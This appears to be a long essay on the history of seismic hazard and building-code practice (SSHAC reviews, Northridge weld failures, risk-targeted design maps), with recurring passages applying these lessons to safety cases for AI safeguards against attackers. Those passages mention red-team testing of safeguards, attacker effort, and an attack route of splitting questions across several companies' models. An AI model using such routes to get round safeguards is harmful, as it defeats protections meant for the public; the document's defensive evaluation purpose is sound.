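Peer reviewers are supposed to guard against a careless integrator. The committee strongly recommended participatory review for complex questions. Reviewers then follow the work throughout and can ask for changes while there is still time to make them, but they lose some independence. The National Research Council's panel worried about losing independence in its own review of the committee, and kept what it called an "arms-length" relationship.

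NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), known as NUREG-2213, revised the guidance in light of experience. It clarified the terms, strengthened the rules for Level 3, supplied the missing guidance on Levels 1 and 2, and set out a more rigorous way to decide whether an old study needs refining, revising or replacing. Its stated aim is to capture the centre, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations", which puts more emphasis on the evidence for a view than on how many experts hold it. By 2018, analysts had used the SSHAC procedure in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan.

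The evidence that the SSHAC procedure works is modest. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared 30 hazard studies, of which 14 followed SSHAC guidelines. They measured each study's epistemic uncertainty as the standard deviation of the logarithm of shaking at a given return period. Most values fell between 0.3 and 0.6, so the 84th percentile was about 1.3 to 1.8 times the median. The SSHAC level made little difference to the average uncertainty, but the values varied more among studies that did not follow the guidelines. The clearest high outlier was Livermore's 1994 result for the Vogtle plant in Georgia, at about twice the average, even though Livermore had revised its method by then. A few outliers account for much of the extra variation, and the comparison cannot show whether any study's hazard curve is correct.

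The Swiss PEGASOS study, a Level 4 project covering four nuclear plant sites, shows a similar pattern. At one of the sites, Beznau, PEGASOS and a later Level 4 study had uncertainties of 0.35 to 0.57. Two national studies and a regional one gave comparable values there. The expensive Level 4 procedure did not produce a visibly different spread at Beznau, though the spread may have been better documented.

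### Yucca Mountain and shaking that rock may not carry

In the 1990s, the US government planned to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Six teams of three experts assessed the earthquake sources, and seven experts working individually assessed ground motion. This Level 4 study reported more uncertainty than an earlier, simpler one. For slow shaking with a return period of 10,000 years, the standard deviation rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, which Aldama-Bustos and Douglas attribute to a fuller account of what the experts did not know.

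Nuclear waste stays dangerous for far longer than a power plant operates, so analysts extended the hazard curves to a rate of 1 in 100 million a year. At that rate, the estimated shaking was so strong that geophysicists doubted rock could transmit it.

The scatter in ground motion helps explain why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an earthquake happens once in 10,000 years, its median shaking at the site is 0.5 g, and the logarithm of the shaking has a standard deviation of 0.6. A rate of 1 in 100 million per year then corresponds to the strongest 1 in 10,000 of these motions, which begin 3.7 standard deviations above the median. That is 0.5 × exp(0.6 × 3.7), or more than 4.6 g. Rarer targets give higher values without limit, because the bell curve has no end. Baker notes that a physical limit almost certainly exists, since the ground would shatter or otherwise fail. He thinks this limit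 has no practical effect on ordinary buildings but may matter for waste repositories.

Scientists used two kinds of evidence to constrain the hazard curves. They calculated physical upper bounds on shaking from the stress that faults can release and the strength of the rock, and these bounds limit the extreme end of the curves. They also studied precariously balanced rocks, which moderate shaking would topple. One that has stood for a long time is evidence against frequent strong shaking.

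For example, suppose a boulder has stood for 10,000 years and would fall at 0.3 g. If the return period of 0.3 g is 2,000 years in one branch of a logic tree, the boulder's chance of surviving is exp(−5), or 0.7 percent. If it is 20,000 years in another branch, the chance is exp(−0.5), or 61 percent. If the two branches began with equal weights, Bayes' theorem reduces the first branch's weight to about 1 percent. The boulder's survival is therefore evidence against models that predict too much shaking over thousands of years, and giving those models less weight lowers the curves that analysts extrapolate from them. It can't directly test a rate of 1 in 100 million a year, because the boulder hasn't stood for long enough.

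AI safeguards may offer a weaker version of this evidence. If attackers have worked on a safeguard for a year with no known success, that counts against models that predict frequent failures. The evidence is weaker because a successful attacker may keep quiet, while a fallen boulder is easy to see.

### Disagreement in an AI safety case

An AI developer's threat level should come with an independent integrator's record of the expert disagreement behind it. Suppose five experts estimate how many attackers a year will exceed the threat level, and their answers are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 20. The median is 0.2, or one attacker every five years, and the mean is 4.2 a year. The estimate of 20 accounts for 95 percent of the mean. A reader who sees only the median or only the mean cannot tell that the safety case depends on whether that estimate is right, or ask what evidence would settle it.

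The integrator also has to make sure that the experts are answering the same question. An expert who gives a safeguard a 10 percent chance of failing against 100 hours of skilled work might mean that one attacker in ten would succeed, or that there is a 10 percent chance of a flaw that every such attacker would find. With ten independent attackers, the chance of at least one success is 65 percent under the first reading and 10 percent under the second, but under the second, if one attacker succeeds, they all do. The Peach Bottom panel had a similar ambiguity, and anyone who collects expert estimates of AI risk could run into it.

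In SSHAC's terms, a developer's safeguards team is a natural proponent of its own safeguards, and an outside critic may be a proponent too. Neither should decide how much weight the other's view gets. The integrator needs access to confidential evidence, but their income and promotion should not depend on the model's release. The seismic procedure does not fully achieve this independence, because the project's sponsor pays for both the study and the integrator. Independent reviewers who join early would help if they can publish their objections.

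The obvious difficulty in applying this process to AI is time. Power Magazine reported that the joint source model that replaced the Livermore and EPRI models took four years and $7 million, and the committee hoped a hazard study would stay stable for five to ten years. An AI model may be out of date within months. A developer could use something like Level 2 for most questions and hold a workshop only on the one or two estimates that could change the decision. It would also need to agree in advance what new evidence would lead it to reconsider those estimates.

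### Hypotheses missing from the tree

No choice of weights can fix a logic tree that omits the correct hypothesis, because the weights add up to 1 and anything left out has a weight of zero. An analyst could reserve 5 percent for "something else", but would have to invent a hazard curve for it. Veneziano (1982), in *Errors in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, warned that a model of the wrong form can produce a very large bias, especially for rare events, and that more data will not necessarily remove it. More data may only make the analyst more confident in the best of the wrong models.

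Reviewers can search for missing branches, but they usually come from the same field as the experts and may share their assumptions. Before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, official estimates left out magnitudes as large as the one that occurred. In AI, a panel might argue carefully about how long novices will spend on jailbreaks but never consider a group that splits its questions among several companies' models. The panel's range, however wide, would not account for that group.

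Veneziano mentioned that many engineers favoured designing for an event common enough to estimate well, such as the 1,000-year shaking, and demanding more protection against it than they would against a million-year event. An AI developer could likewise set its threat level at an effort that red teams can test, and require the safeguards to withstand that effort with a large margin. This would help if an untested attack were a stronger version of one the red team had tried, but much less if it bypassed the safeguards altogether.

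## 1994: what Northridge showed about untested strength

A large safety margin helps only if the structure really has it. From the 1960s, American engineers believed that steel-framed buildings with welded joints had one of the largest margins of any kind of building. The Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles showed that many of those joints were brittle.

### The earthquake

The Northridge earthquake struck before dawn on 17 January 1994, with a magnitude of 6.7. The California Geological Survey's *Northridge Earthquake, January 17, 1994* reports at least 57 deaths, or 72 according to a later study that included heart attacks. It puts the damage at up to $20 billion and the further economic loss at more than $40 billion.

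The rupture began 19 km beneath the city's northern suburbs on a thrust fault, where one block of crust slides up over another. The fault does not reach the surface, and nobody had mapped it. In *The Magnitude 6.7 Northridge, California, Earthquake of 17 January 1994*, Jones, Aki and colleagues (1994) reported ground speeds of about 130 cm a second near a hospital in Sylmar and more than 170 at an electricity station a few kilometres away, among the fastest then on record. The shaking exceeded the building code's design level, especially at high frequencies. Jones and colleagues thought engineers should regard such motion as normal near a large thrust earthquake.

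Seismologists had missed the fault, but they already knew the area was dangerous. A report still being revised when the earthquake struck ranked the northern San Fernando Valley in the top sixth of southern California for seismic potential. On average, peak accelerations were no more than one standard deviation above predictions based on earlier earthquakes. Jones and colleagues called the cracked welds in steel buildings the "greatest surprise".

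### Frames that cracked instead of bending

A steel moment frame resists sideways forces through rigid joints between its beams and columns. In a strong earthquake, engineers expect the ends of the beams to yield, bending permanently without breaking and absorbing energy as they do. Because engineers trusted this ability, called ductility, building codes let them design a frame for only a fraction of the force it would face if it did not yield. In 1994 the codes divided that force by 12, according to *First the Earth Quakes, then the Law Suits* (Porter and Thomas, 2019). Engineers thought the usual joint could rotate permanently by 0.015 to 0.02 radians, or about one degree, without losing much strength.

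After Northridge, inspectors found joints that had cracked after very little yielding, and others that had cracked before the frame yielded at all. Reis and Bonowitz (2000) report in *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings* that this happened even in some buildings where the shaking was below the design level. Most cracks began at the weld between the column and the bottom flange (the lower plate) of the I-shaped beam. Some extended into the column, and a few crossed it completely.

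Many of the damaged buildings showed no obvious signs of damage. Welders on unfinished buildings found the first cracks. In finished buildings, inspectors had to strip away ceilings, wall coverings and fireproofing to see the joints. Some early counts of damaged buildings were too low ("perhaps as many as a dozen") and others too high (more than 200), partly because inspectors had counted weld flaws that dated from construction. Reis and Bonowitz thought about 100 was probably right. Of 155 buildings where inspectors had checked enough joints to judge, 65 had no damaged joints and 24 had damage at more than a fifth of their joints. No welded steel frame collapsed, and the fractures caused no deaths or serious injuries.

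Engineers had missed the same kind of damage before. The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake near San Francisco cracked joints in at least five welded frames, but engineers found most of this damage only after Northridge prompted them to look. One six-storey building had minor cracks in its finishes in 1989. When inspectors examined its frame in 1996, they found 107 damaged joints.

### Why the welds broke

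Reis and Bonowitz describe several weaknesses at the same spot. In the 1960s, builders began switching to a faster and cheaper welding process. The wire they most often used had no specified toughness, or resistance to crack growth. Welders made the bottom weld while sitting on top of the beam. The beam's web, its vertical plate, was in their way, so they had to stop and restart there, which tended to leave defects in the middle of the weld.

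Builders also left a steel backing bar under the finished weld, as the rules allowed. The bar hid the root of the weld, and ultrasonic inspection was unreliable there.

The stress was also highest there. Designers assumed that the flanges carried the bending and the web carried the shear, but the flanges carried much of the shear as well. Steel mills had meanwhile begun to make beams stronger than specified, and a stronger beam puts more force on the weld before the beam yields.

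Finally, the beams had become larger. In early frames, nearly every joint helped resist earthquakes, so the members could be small. As labour became more expensive, designers used fewer rigid joints and made the beams they connected much larger. For the same sideways sway, the strain in a beam's flange rises with the beam's depth-to-span ratio. In a simple elastic model, replacing a 24-inch beam with a 36-inch one of the same span increases the strain by half.

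### What the laboratory tests had covered

Researchers had tested more than a hundred of these joints over 30 years, but none of the beams was deeper than 24 inches or heavier than 76 pounds per foot. Many of the fractures found after Northridge involved beams 30 or 36 inches deep, weighing up to 300 pounds per foot. The table lists five of the test programmes that Reis and Bonowitz reviewed.

| Researchers | Joints tested | Deepest beam | Result | Their conclusion |
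|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov and Pinkney, 1969 | 24 | 8 inches | Most were ductile, but some welds fractured | "Very reliable" |
| Popov and Stephen, 1972 | 8 | 24 inches | All yielded well, but four of the five with bolted webs broke abruptly | Excellent ductility |
| Popov, Amin and colleagues, 1985 | 8 | 18 inches | Only two stayed ductile to the end | Design criteria verified |
| Tsai and Popov, 1988 | 18 | 21 inches | Four of the eight typical joints exceeded 0.01 radians | Weld fractures are dangerous |
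| Engelhardt and Husain, 1993 | 8 | 24 inches | One reached 0.015 radians | Serious concern about the joint |

The 1985 tests used half-size joints to check the design of a 47-storey building in San Francisco whose real beams would be 36 inches deep. Many of the smaller joints had also broken too early, so beam size was only part of the problem. Researchers tended to blame poor workmanship and set those failures aside. When Engelhardt and Husain suggested that faulty welding and inspection might be common in the industry, a prominent welding expert called the idea "very much out of line". Inspections after the earthquake found the same faults in many buildings.

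Popov and Pinkney advised caution about extrapolating to other beam sizes in 1969, and another pair of engineers repeated the warning in 1972. The 1988 Uniform Building Code still approved the standard joint for beams of any size. Egor Popov, the leading Californian researcher on these frames, later regretted that he "wasn't sufficiently loudmouthed" about the problem. Engelhardt and Husain's paper appeared a month before the earthquake.

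Laboratories had also run too few tests. Suppose a laboratory tests eight identical joints and none fails. At 95 percent confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31 percent, because eight joints that each had a 69 percent chance of passing would all pass about 5 percent of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5 percent, the laboratory would need 59 passes in a row.

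### Full-size tests and a new list of joints

Builders in Los Angeles kept using the old joint through the spring of 1994, because building departments had neither the authority nor the data to stop them. The county suspended its approval in July and the city in August. On 14 September, the organisation that published the Uniform Building Code removed the approved joint by emergency vote. After that, designers had to support each new joint with cyclic tests, in which a machine bends a specimen back and forth.

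The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for most of the research that followed. The SAC Joint Venture, a partnership of Californian structural engineers, the Applied Technology Council and eight universities, ran more than 120 full-scale tests in its second phase alone. It concluded that the old joint was inherently prone to brittle fracture. Results from SAC and other laboratories showed that deeper beams could bend less and that tougher weld metal helped significantly.

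In June 2000, SAC published *Recommended Seismic Design Criteria for New Steel Moment-Frame Buildings* (FEMA 350), by Hamburger, Hooper and colleagues. It lists nine types of prequalified connection, which designers can use within set limits without testing them again. In one type, fabricators trim the beam's flanges a short distance from the column so that the beam yields there, which protects the weld. FEMA 350 also specifies the tests needed to use any other connection or to extend the limits of a prequalified one.

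Reis and Bonowitz objected that the new system's requirement of two or three matching tests ignored reliability, as engineers had before Northridge. They had a point, because three passes in three tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63 percent. The larger body of tests behind a prequalified joint is better evidence.

### A separate correction to the hazard

Engineers changed the hazard side as well. *The seismic provisions of the 1997 Uniform Building Code* (Bachman and Bonneville, 2000) lists near-source effects among that edition's significant revisions. Two near-source factors, Na and Nv, raise the design forces for buildings close to an active fault. According to *Active Fault Near-Source Zones Within and Bordering the State of California*, to apply them geologists need to know that the fault exists and has moved in roughly the last 12,000 years, where it is, how fast it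 slips, and how large an earthquake it can produce. An unrecognised fault adds nothing to the factors, so they would not have raised the design forces on account of the Northridge fault before 1994.

FEMA also listed the near-source procedures and a new steel standard as separate changes in its 1997 model provisions. Neither change could have replaced the other. Under Porter and Thomas's divisor of 12, if a frame would need 12 units of strength to survive the design shaking without yielding, the code requires one unit and relies on ductility for the rest. Raising the design shaking by half raises the requirement to 1.5 units. If the joints break as soon as the beams start to yield, the frame still falls far short of the 12 units it needed for the original shaking.

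This is an extreme case, since many frames are stronger than the code requires. Two buildings that one SAC team studied had 3.5 to 4 times the minimum strength. But higher design forces could also have led designers to choose larger beams, even further from the sizes that researchers had tested.

### The buildings already standing

The new rules did not fix joints in existing buildings, because building codes rarely apply retroactively. In February 1995, Los Angeles ordered owners to inspect certain steel frames and repair any damaged joints. To get the order passed, city officials had limited it to areas with known serious damage, which cut the number of buildings from about 1,000 to 300. Those areas did not include downtown, which had many of the tallest frames. Officials then dropped residential buildings after owners objected.

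Porter and Thomas reported in 2019 that most of the older frames were still standing without a retrofit. They counted about 740 Californian buildings of ten or more storeys built from 1960 to 1994, most of which had the old joints, and thought there were many more shorter buildings. Fixing one joint cost about $25,000 in 2000, and a building can have hundreds. In 2018, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required local authorities to list potentially hazardous buildings, including those with the older frames.

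The size of the remaining danger is uncertain. Porter and Thomas suggest that a typical old frame might suffer life-threatening damage at a tenth to an eighth of the design shaking. That seems too pessimistic, given that 65 of the 155 well-inspected frames had no damaged joints in 1994. But few steel frames stood where the shaking was strongest, so their survival is weak evidence of how they would do in a worse earthquake.

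### Hazard errors and strength errors in a safeguard

Northridge exposed both hazard errors, which are wrong estimates of how often severe events happen or what form they take, and strength errors, which are wrong estimates of what a structure can withstand. A safety case for an AI model can contain either kind, and a higher threat level only addresses hazard errors.

Suppose a developer's red team attacks its safeguards for 20 hours without success, and the developer claims they would withstand 100 hours. Critics argue that real attackers are more persistent, so the developer raises its threat level to 200 hours. If it neither strengthens the safeguards nor tests them for longer, it has only made the extrapolation worse, from five times the tested effort to ten.

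Extrapolation can also happen when the claim stays the same. The standard steel joint hardly changed while the beams it connected grew larger. A developer might similarly reuse a safeguard on a more capable model, or test a filter alone and assume it works equally well in the finished product.

Different evidence reveals each error:

| | Hazard error | Strength error |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistaken estimate** | How many attackers exceed the threat level, or which methods they use | How much effort the safeguards withstand |
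| **Evidence at Northridge** | An unmapped fault and shaking above the code's level | Joints that cracked below the design shaking |
| **Evidence in a safeguard** | More attempts, longer attempts or new methods than expected, even if they all fail | Success with less effort than the threat level |
| **Remedy** | Revise the threat level, then strengthen and retest | Strengthen and retest, or claim less |

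A successful attack can occur, though rarely, even when the estimates of safeguard strength and attack rate are both right. If the threat level is 100 hours and the attacker needed 300, the safeguards may be as strong as the developer claimed, and the estimated rate of such attacks may also be right. If the attacker needed only ten hours, the claim about strength was false. To tell whether either estimate was wrong, investigators have to find out how skilled the attacker was and how long the attack took, including any time other people spent on a method the attacker copied.

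Errors in estimating strength can also stay hidden, as the cracks from Loma Prieta did. After a known wave of attacks, a developer could therefore examine a sample of the conversations its filters let through, even if nobody has reported harm.

The developer should also test the system it releases up to the threat level it claims the system can withstand. This will not always be possible, because nobody can rehearse a year-long attack by a well-funded group before every release. In that case, the developer could set limits as FEMA 350 does, by stating the range of effort, attackers and models its tests covered and treating any claim beyond that range as unproven until new tests extend it.

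## 1997 to 2025: from equal shaking to equal risk of collapse

While some engineers rewrote the rules for steel joints after Northridge, a committee of more than 30 engineers and scientists reconsidered how much shaking American buildings should have to survive. The Building Seismic Safety Council's *BSSC Project 17 Final Report* (2019) describes this effort, known as Project 97, as partly a response to the 1988 earthquake in Armenia. That earthquake had a magnitude of only 6.8 and struck on a known fault, but hundreds of buildings collapsed and an estimated 25,000 to 50,000 people died. The committee wanted to prevent a similar disaster in an American city after a rare but foreseeable earthquake, such as a repeat of the 1886 Charleston earthquake or the 1811 and 1812 earthquakes near New Madrid, Missouri.

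### Why the 475-year motion left unequal margins

In coastal California, large earthquakes happen often enough that the 475-year motion is already unusually strong for the faults nearby. They are less frequent in the central United States. In the 1990s, scientists thought a map needed a return period of more than 2,000 years to capture the shaking from a repeat of the New Madrid earthquakes.

The difference shows up in the slope of the hazard curve. Over a limited range, many hazard curves are close to

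H(a) = c × a^(−k)

where H(a) is the yearly rate at which shaking exceeds a, c is a constant for the site, and k is the slope. Take two invented sites. Where k is 3, the 2,475-year motion is 1.7 times the 475-year motion. Where k is 1, it is 5.2 times as strong. If every building collapses at exactly 1.5 times its design motion, a building designed for the 475-year motion collapses about once in 1,600 years at the first site and once in 710 years at the second.

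Project 97 therefore proposed mapping the motion with a 2 percent chance of exceedance in 50 years, which has a return period of 2,475 years. Western engineers objected that designing for such strong shaking was unreasonable and too expensive. They considered a return period of about 500 years appropriate for their region, while about 2,000 seemed right for the centre and east. The committee thought a single national return period was essential for fairness and practicality.

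### The two-thirds factor and the cap

The compromise kept the 2,475-year map but let engineers design for two-thirds of the mapped motion. They believed that a typical building could withstand 1.5 times its design motion with little risk of collapse, so a building designed for two-thirds of the mapped motion should survive the full mapped motion. The factor also kept design forces in much of coastal California close to their previous levels.

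The committee also capped the mapped motion near major active faults. The council gives an approximate formula that explains why:

percentile of the motion = 1 − (return period of the earthquake ÷ return period of the motion)

If a fault ruptures every 250 years, the 2,500-year motion is at the 90th percentile of the shaking its earthquakes cause at the site. Committee members thought it unreasonable to design for such an extreme, and they suspected that much of the scatter came from crude ground-motion models. They limited the mapped value to 1.5 times the median shaking from the fault's characteristic earthquake, which has the magnitude seismologists considered the best estimate for that fault. This limit was roughly the 84th percentile. *Development of Maximum Considered Earthquake Ground Motion Maps* (Leyendecker, Hunt and colleagues, 2000) makes clear that the finished maps also relied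 on engineering judgement.

### Targeting the risk of collapse

Some cities in the south-east refused to adopt the new maps, which showed motions there comparable to California's. A second committee, Project 07, looked for a better basis for the maps. In *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States*, Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007) proposed choosing each site's design motion so that buildings everywhere would have the same chance of collapse.

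Their method combines the site's hazard curve with a fragility curve. Nobody knows exactly how much shaking a building can take, so they treat its capacity as a random quantity with a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm is β, which they put at 0.8. They also assume that a building has a 10 percent chance of collapse at the mapped motion. The yearly rate of collapse is

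λ(collapse) = ∫ H(a) f(a) da, from a = 0 to infinity

where f(a) is the probability density that the building's capacity is a. For each possible capacity, the integral takes the rate of shaking that exceeds it and weights that rate by how likely the capacity is. Analysts then raise or lower the mapped motion, which moves the assumed capacity with it, until the chance of collapse in 50 years is 1 percent.

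The integral has a simple solution if the hazard curve has the form c × a^(−k). Hadjian, in *Extension of Seismic Zonation Maps for Design at Any Preselected Failure Probability*, credits it to Kennedy and Short (1994). With median capacity m, the average of a^(−k) over a lognormal distribution is m^(−k) × exp(k²β²/2), so

λ(collapse) = H(m) × exp(k²β²/2)

If engineers knew the capacity was exactly m, the rate of collapse would be H(m). The second factor multiplies this rate to account for uncertainty about the capacity, and it is never below 1. Real hazard curves bend downward on logarithmic axes, so the formula tends to overestimate the rate of collapse. In Hadjian's example, with the slope measured around the design level, the estimate was 13 to 27 percent too high.

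Suppose that k is 2, β is 0.6, and a building has a 10 percent chance of collapse at the 2,475-year motion.

1. The 10th percentile of a lognormal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations below the median, so the median capacity is exp(1.28 × 0.6), or 2.16 times the 2,475-year motion.
2. Shaking that strong has a yearly rate of (1/2,475) ÷ 2.16², or about 0.87 in 10,000.
3. The uncertainty factor is exp(2² × 0.6² / 2), or 2.05.
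4. The rate of collapse is 0.87 × 2.05, or about 1.8 in 10,000 a year, which gives a 0.9 percent chance in 50 years.

About three-quarters of this risk comes from shaking stronger than the 2,475-year motion. The rest comes from weaker shaking, which is more common and sometimes causes a weak building to collapse.

Luco and colleagues compared a site near San Francisco with one near Memphis, Tennessee. The 2,475-year motions were similar, at 1.38 g and 1.29 g, but the chance of collapse in 50 years was 1.1 percent near San Francisco and 0.7 percent near Memphis. To bring both to 1 percent, the motion had to rise to 1.44 g near San Francisco and could fall to 1.04 g near Memphis. The San Francisco curve is steeper, so shaking somewhat below the mapped level is much more common there. For the liquefied gas tanks in New York and San Francisco, by contrast, the flatter curve meant more risk. Whether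 a steeper or flatter curve means more risk depends on the size of the safety margin and how uncertain the strength is.

The method entered the council's model provisions in 2009, followed by ASCE 7-10 (the 2010 edition of the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for building loads) and the 2012 International Building Code. But a single generic fragility curve may understate the risk in places where earthquakes differ from those used to develop it, according to *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (2015). *Implications of seismic design values for economic losses* (Cook, Liel and colleagues, 2019) found that equal collapse risk did not produce equal economic losses.

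### Unequal risk under the cap

The new maps kept the cap, so they did not equalise the risk near the most active faults. In *A Risk-Targeted Alternative to Deterministic Capping*, Luco, Liu and Rukstales (2017) calculated that 11 to 12 million people lived where the cap applied. The chance of collapse in 50 years there was typically 2 to 3 percent, but it reached 9.5 percent along parts of the San Andreas Fault, where the mapped motion had a return period of only 181 years. Luco and colleagues suggested replacing the cap with explicit risk targets that rose with the hazard, up to about 3 percent. This would have changed the mapped motion by less than 20 percent for most people in the capped areas.

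A third committee, Project 17, looked for a way to remove the cap. Scientists had come to think that large New Madrid earthquakes happened about every 500 years. Hamburger, Luco and colleagues (2017), in *Recommendations of Project '17 Planning Committee for Next-Generation Ground Motion Maps*, noted that a motion with a 5 percent chance of exceedance in 50 years might now be rare enough to capture them. According to the council's report, a return period of about 1,250 years with no cap would have given a nearly uniform collapse risk of 1.5 percent in 50 years. But if the earthquake that dominates the hazard in Charleston or New York happened, shaking there would have about a 50 percent chance of exceeding the new mapped level for short buildings. The committee considered this unacceptable and kept both the 1 percent target and the cap, though not unanimously. Luco and Rezaeian (2021), in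 *Use of the 2018 USGS National Seismic Hazard Model*, report that the 2020 provisions also kept both but redefined the earthquakes used to set the cap.

### Haphazard return periods and the cost of rare events

In *Resetting the Economics of Seismic Strengthening in Areas of Lower Seismicity*, Paret, Searer and colleagues (2020) object to the two-thirds factor. They use each city's hazard curve to find how often shaking exceeds two-thirds of the mapped motion, the level engineers actually design for. They call the result the effective return period.

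| City | Effective return period, 1998 standard (years) | Effective return period, 2016 standard (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland (capped) | 600 | 380 |
| Seattle | 1,200 | 730 |
| New Madrid | 1,600 | 730 |
| Salt Lake City | 1,100 | 930 |
| Charleston | 1,550 | 1,070 |
| New York | not given | 1,270 |

The slope of the hazard curve explains much of this variation. Two-thirds of a 2,475-year motion has a return period of 2,475 ÷ 1.5^k years, where k is the slope. That is about 730 years if k is 3 and 1,650 if k is 1. Paret and colleagues call the outcomes haphazard and say that cities with lower seismic hazard have to design for rarer events. They knew of no published justification for the disparity.

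There was at least a partial defence for letting the return period of the design motion vary between sites. As Luco and colleagues point out, the commentary to the 2003 provisions said that a uniform chance of exceeding the design motion had not produced a uniform chance of failure. Equal protection from collapse requires different return periods where hazard curves have different slopes. This defence does not work for Oakland, where the cap on the design motion shortens the return period and raises the risk.

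The cost objection is harder to answer. STRUCTURE magazine's *Reconsidering Costs in Areas of Lower Seismicity* estimates that over 20 years, earthquakes would do an average of $575,000 in damage to an existing $20 million office building in Oakland, about $260,000 in Seattle or Salt Lake City, and $12,000 or less in New York or Washington. Strengthening such a building could easily cost several million dollars. The article also cites the 2011 earthquake at Mineral, Virginia, which shook many old buildings, including many of unreinforced brick, at or above modern design levels. Nobody died, and the damage totaled only $200 to $300 million.

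The estimates cover only physical damage, not deaths or lost business. They also concern strengthening old buildings, whereas the 1978 committee expected its rules to add less than 1 percent to the price of a new building. One earthquake without deaths is weak evidence about the rarer disasters that Project 97 was concerned with. Still, a city that spends millions to prevent a few thousand dollars of expected damage should be able to say how many deaths it expects to prevent.

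### Stricter targets for hospitals and nuclear plants

American codes sort buildings into risk categories by the consequences of failure. Most buildings belong to Category II. According to slides from the Applied Technology Council, a building belongs to Category III if its failure could put many lives at risk or cause mass disruption. Category IV covers hospitals, fire stations and other buildings that a city needs after an earthquake. The slides also describe a military Category V for buildings such as missile command centres. STRUCTURE magazine (2015) gives the accepted chances of collapse at the mapped motion for Categories II to IV. The last column below applies the formula, again with k = 2, β = 0.6 and a mapped motion with a return period of 2,475 years.

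| Risk category | Accepted chance of collapse at the mapped motion | Calculated chance of collapse in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| II: ordinary buildings | 10% | 0.9% |
| III: high consequences | 6% | 0.6% |
| IV: essential facilities | 3% | 0.4% |
| V: military, national security | Under 1% | Under 0.3% |

A hospital's accepted chance of collapse at the mapped motion is less than a third of an office block's. Its calculated chance over 50 years is about half the office block's, because that figure also includes stronger shaking, in which both buildings are more likely to collapse and their chances differ less.

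Engineers work toward these targets by multiplying the design forces by an importance factor, 1.25 for Category III and 1.5 for Category IV. In the formula, raising a building's strength by half divides the rate of collapse by 1.5^k, or 2.25 when k is 2. Hadjian used steeper curves and found that the average time between failures roughly doubled with each step up in the factor.

Nuclear plants have a much stricter target than ordinary buildings. Luco and colleagues describe ASCE 43-05, a 2005 standard for nuclear facilities, which starts from a motion with a yearly rate of, for example, 1 in 10,000. It then multiplies the motion by a factor that depends on the slope of the hazard curve, so that the structure's chance of failure is about 1 in 100,000 a year. The 1 percent target for ordinary buildings is equivalent to about 20 in 100,000 a year.

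### Is a 10 percent chance of collapse acceptable?

In 2018, The New York Times quoted the seismologist Lucy Jones: "Ten percent of buildings will collapse, I don't understand why that's acceptable." *Will One-Tenth of San Francisco's Tall Buildings Topple in the Big One?* (2019), by the disaster-loss modeling company AIR Worldwide, argues that people had misread the figure. The 10 percent applies to a new building that experiences the mapped motion, and most buildings in a large earthquake experience less. In one large-earthquake scenario, only about 15 percent of buildings would face shaking above that level. AIR thought Jones had probably been quoted out of context and had meant a scenario that included old, weak buildings.

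AIR also modelled 39 existing high-rises in San Francisco. In a repeat of the 1906 earthquake, their average chance of partial or complete collapse was 8 percent, or 3 percent if owners had rebuilt them to 2015 standards. For shaking at the 2,475-year level, the averages were 20 and 7 percent. Hamburger and colleagues say knowledgeable engineers generally believe the official procedure significantly overestimates the collapse risk of most real buildings.

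These replies correct the figure without showing that it is acceptable. Engineers arrived at 10 percent mainly by analysing model buildings that met the existing code. Luco and colleagues chose 1 percent in 50 years because it was about the average in the western United States under the existing maps. The targets therefore describe what codes already achieved, and nobody derived them from the number of deaths the public would tolerate.

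An average over 50 years also doesn't show how deaths would cluster. If, hypothetically, the mapped motion struck 1,000 new buildings at once, about 100 would collapse, according to the official figures. A city might reasonably accept a 1 percent risk to each building but not 100 collapses in one earthquake.

### Limits on the risk of death

In *Assessing the Life-Safety Risk for the Proposed Technical Specification (TS) 1170.5*, Hulsey, Elwood and colleagues (2025) estimated the yearly chance that an earthquake would kill a person in an ordinary building designed to a draft New Zealand rule. The rule would keep a design motion with a yearly rate of 1 in 500. For each site, the team sampled 5,000 fragility curves to represent the variety of buildings the rule would allow. The median building capacity ranged from three to nine times the design motion, and a collapse had a 10 percent chance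 of killing a given occupant.

The working group behind the rule considered a yearly risk of 1 to 10 in a million tolerable. It wanted the average building's risk to fall within that range and nine in ten buildings to have a risk below about 20 in a million. The draft met both conditions across 12 locations, several soil types and buildings of different heights. Dunedin had a higher risk than Wellington because a nearby fault that rarely ruptures flattens Dunedin's hazard curve. The group decided correcting such differences was not worth the extra complexity.

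Hulsey and colleagues call this approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-targeted", because the group chose the design motion first and checked the risk afterwards. They argue that showing the whole spread of risk is more transparent than a single target, which people may mistake for the risk of every building. For large buildings, including those with more than 5,000 occupants, the rule uses a rate of 1 in 1,000 because society is more averse to one disaster with many deaths than to the same number of deaths in separate accidents. That rate roughly halves each occupant's risk.

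If 10 percent of occupants die in a collapse, the American target implies a risk of about 20 deaths per million people a year, twice the upper end of New Zealand's range. Part of the gap may come from different assumptions about building strength. The New Zealand study puts a typical building's capacity at six times the design motion, while the figures in Luco and colleagues' paper imply about four.

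Regulators disagree on the limit too. Hulsey and colleagues cite a review of criteria in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Australia, Hong Kong and Iceland, whose upper limits ranged from 1 to 100 in a million per year. In *Earthquake Risk Tolerance for Building Codes*, Kakoty (2025) describes a continuing project that compares regulators' limits worldwide and has found large differences. Kakoty argues for separating acceptable risks from merely tolerable ones.

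### Deriving the threat level from tolerable harm

An AI developer or its regulator should first set the tolerable risk of harm, then derive the threat level from it. Like the 475-year map, a rule that all safeguards must withstand 200 hours of skilled attack would seem equally strict for everyone but leave unequal risks of harm.

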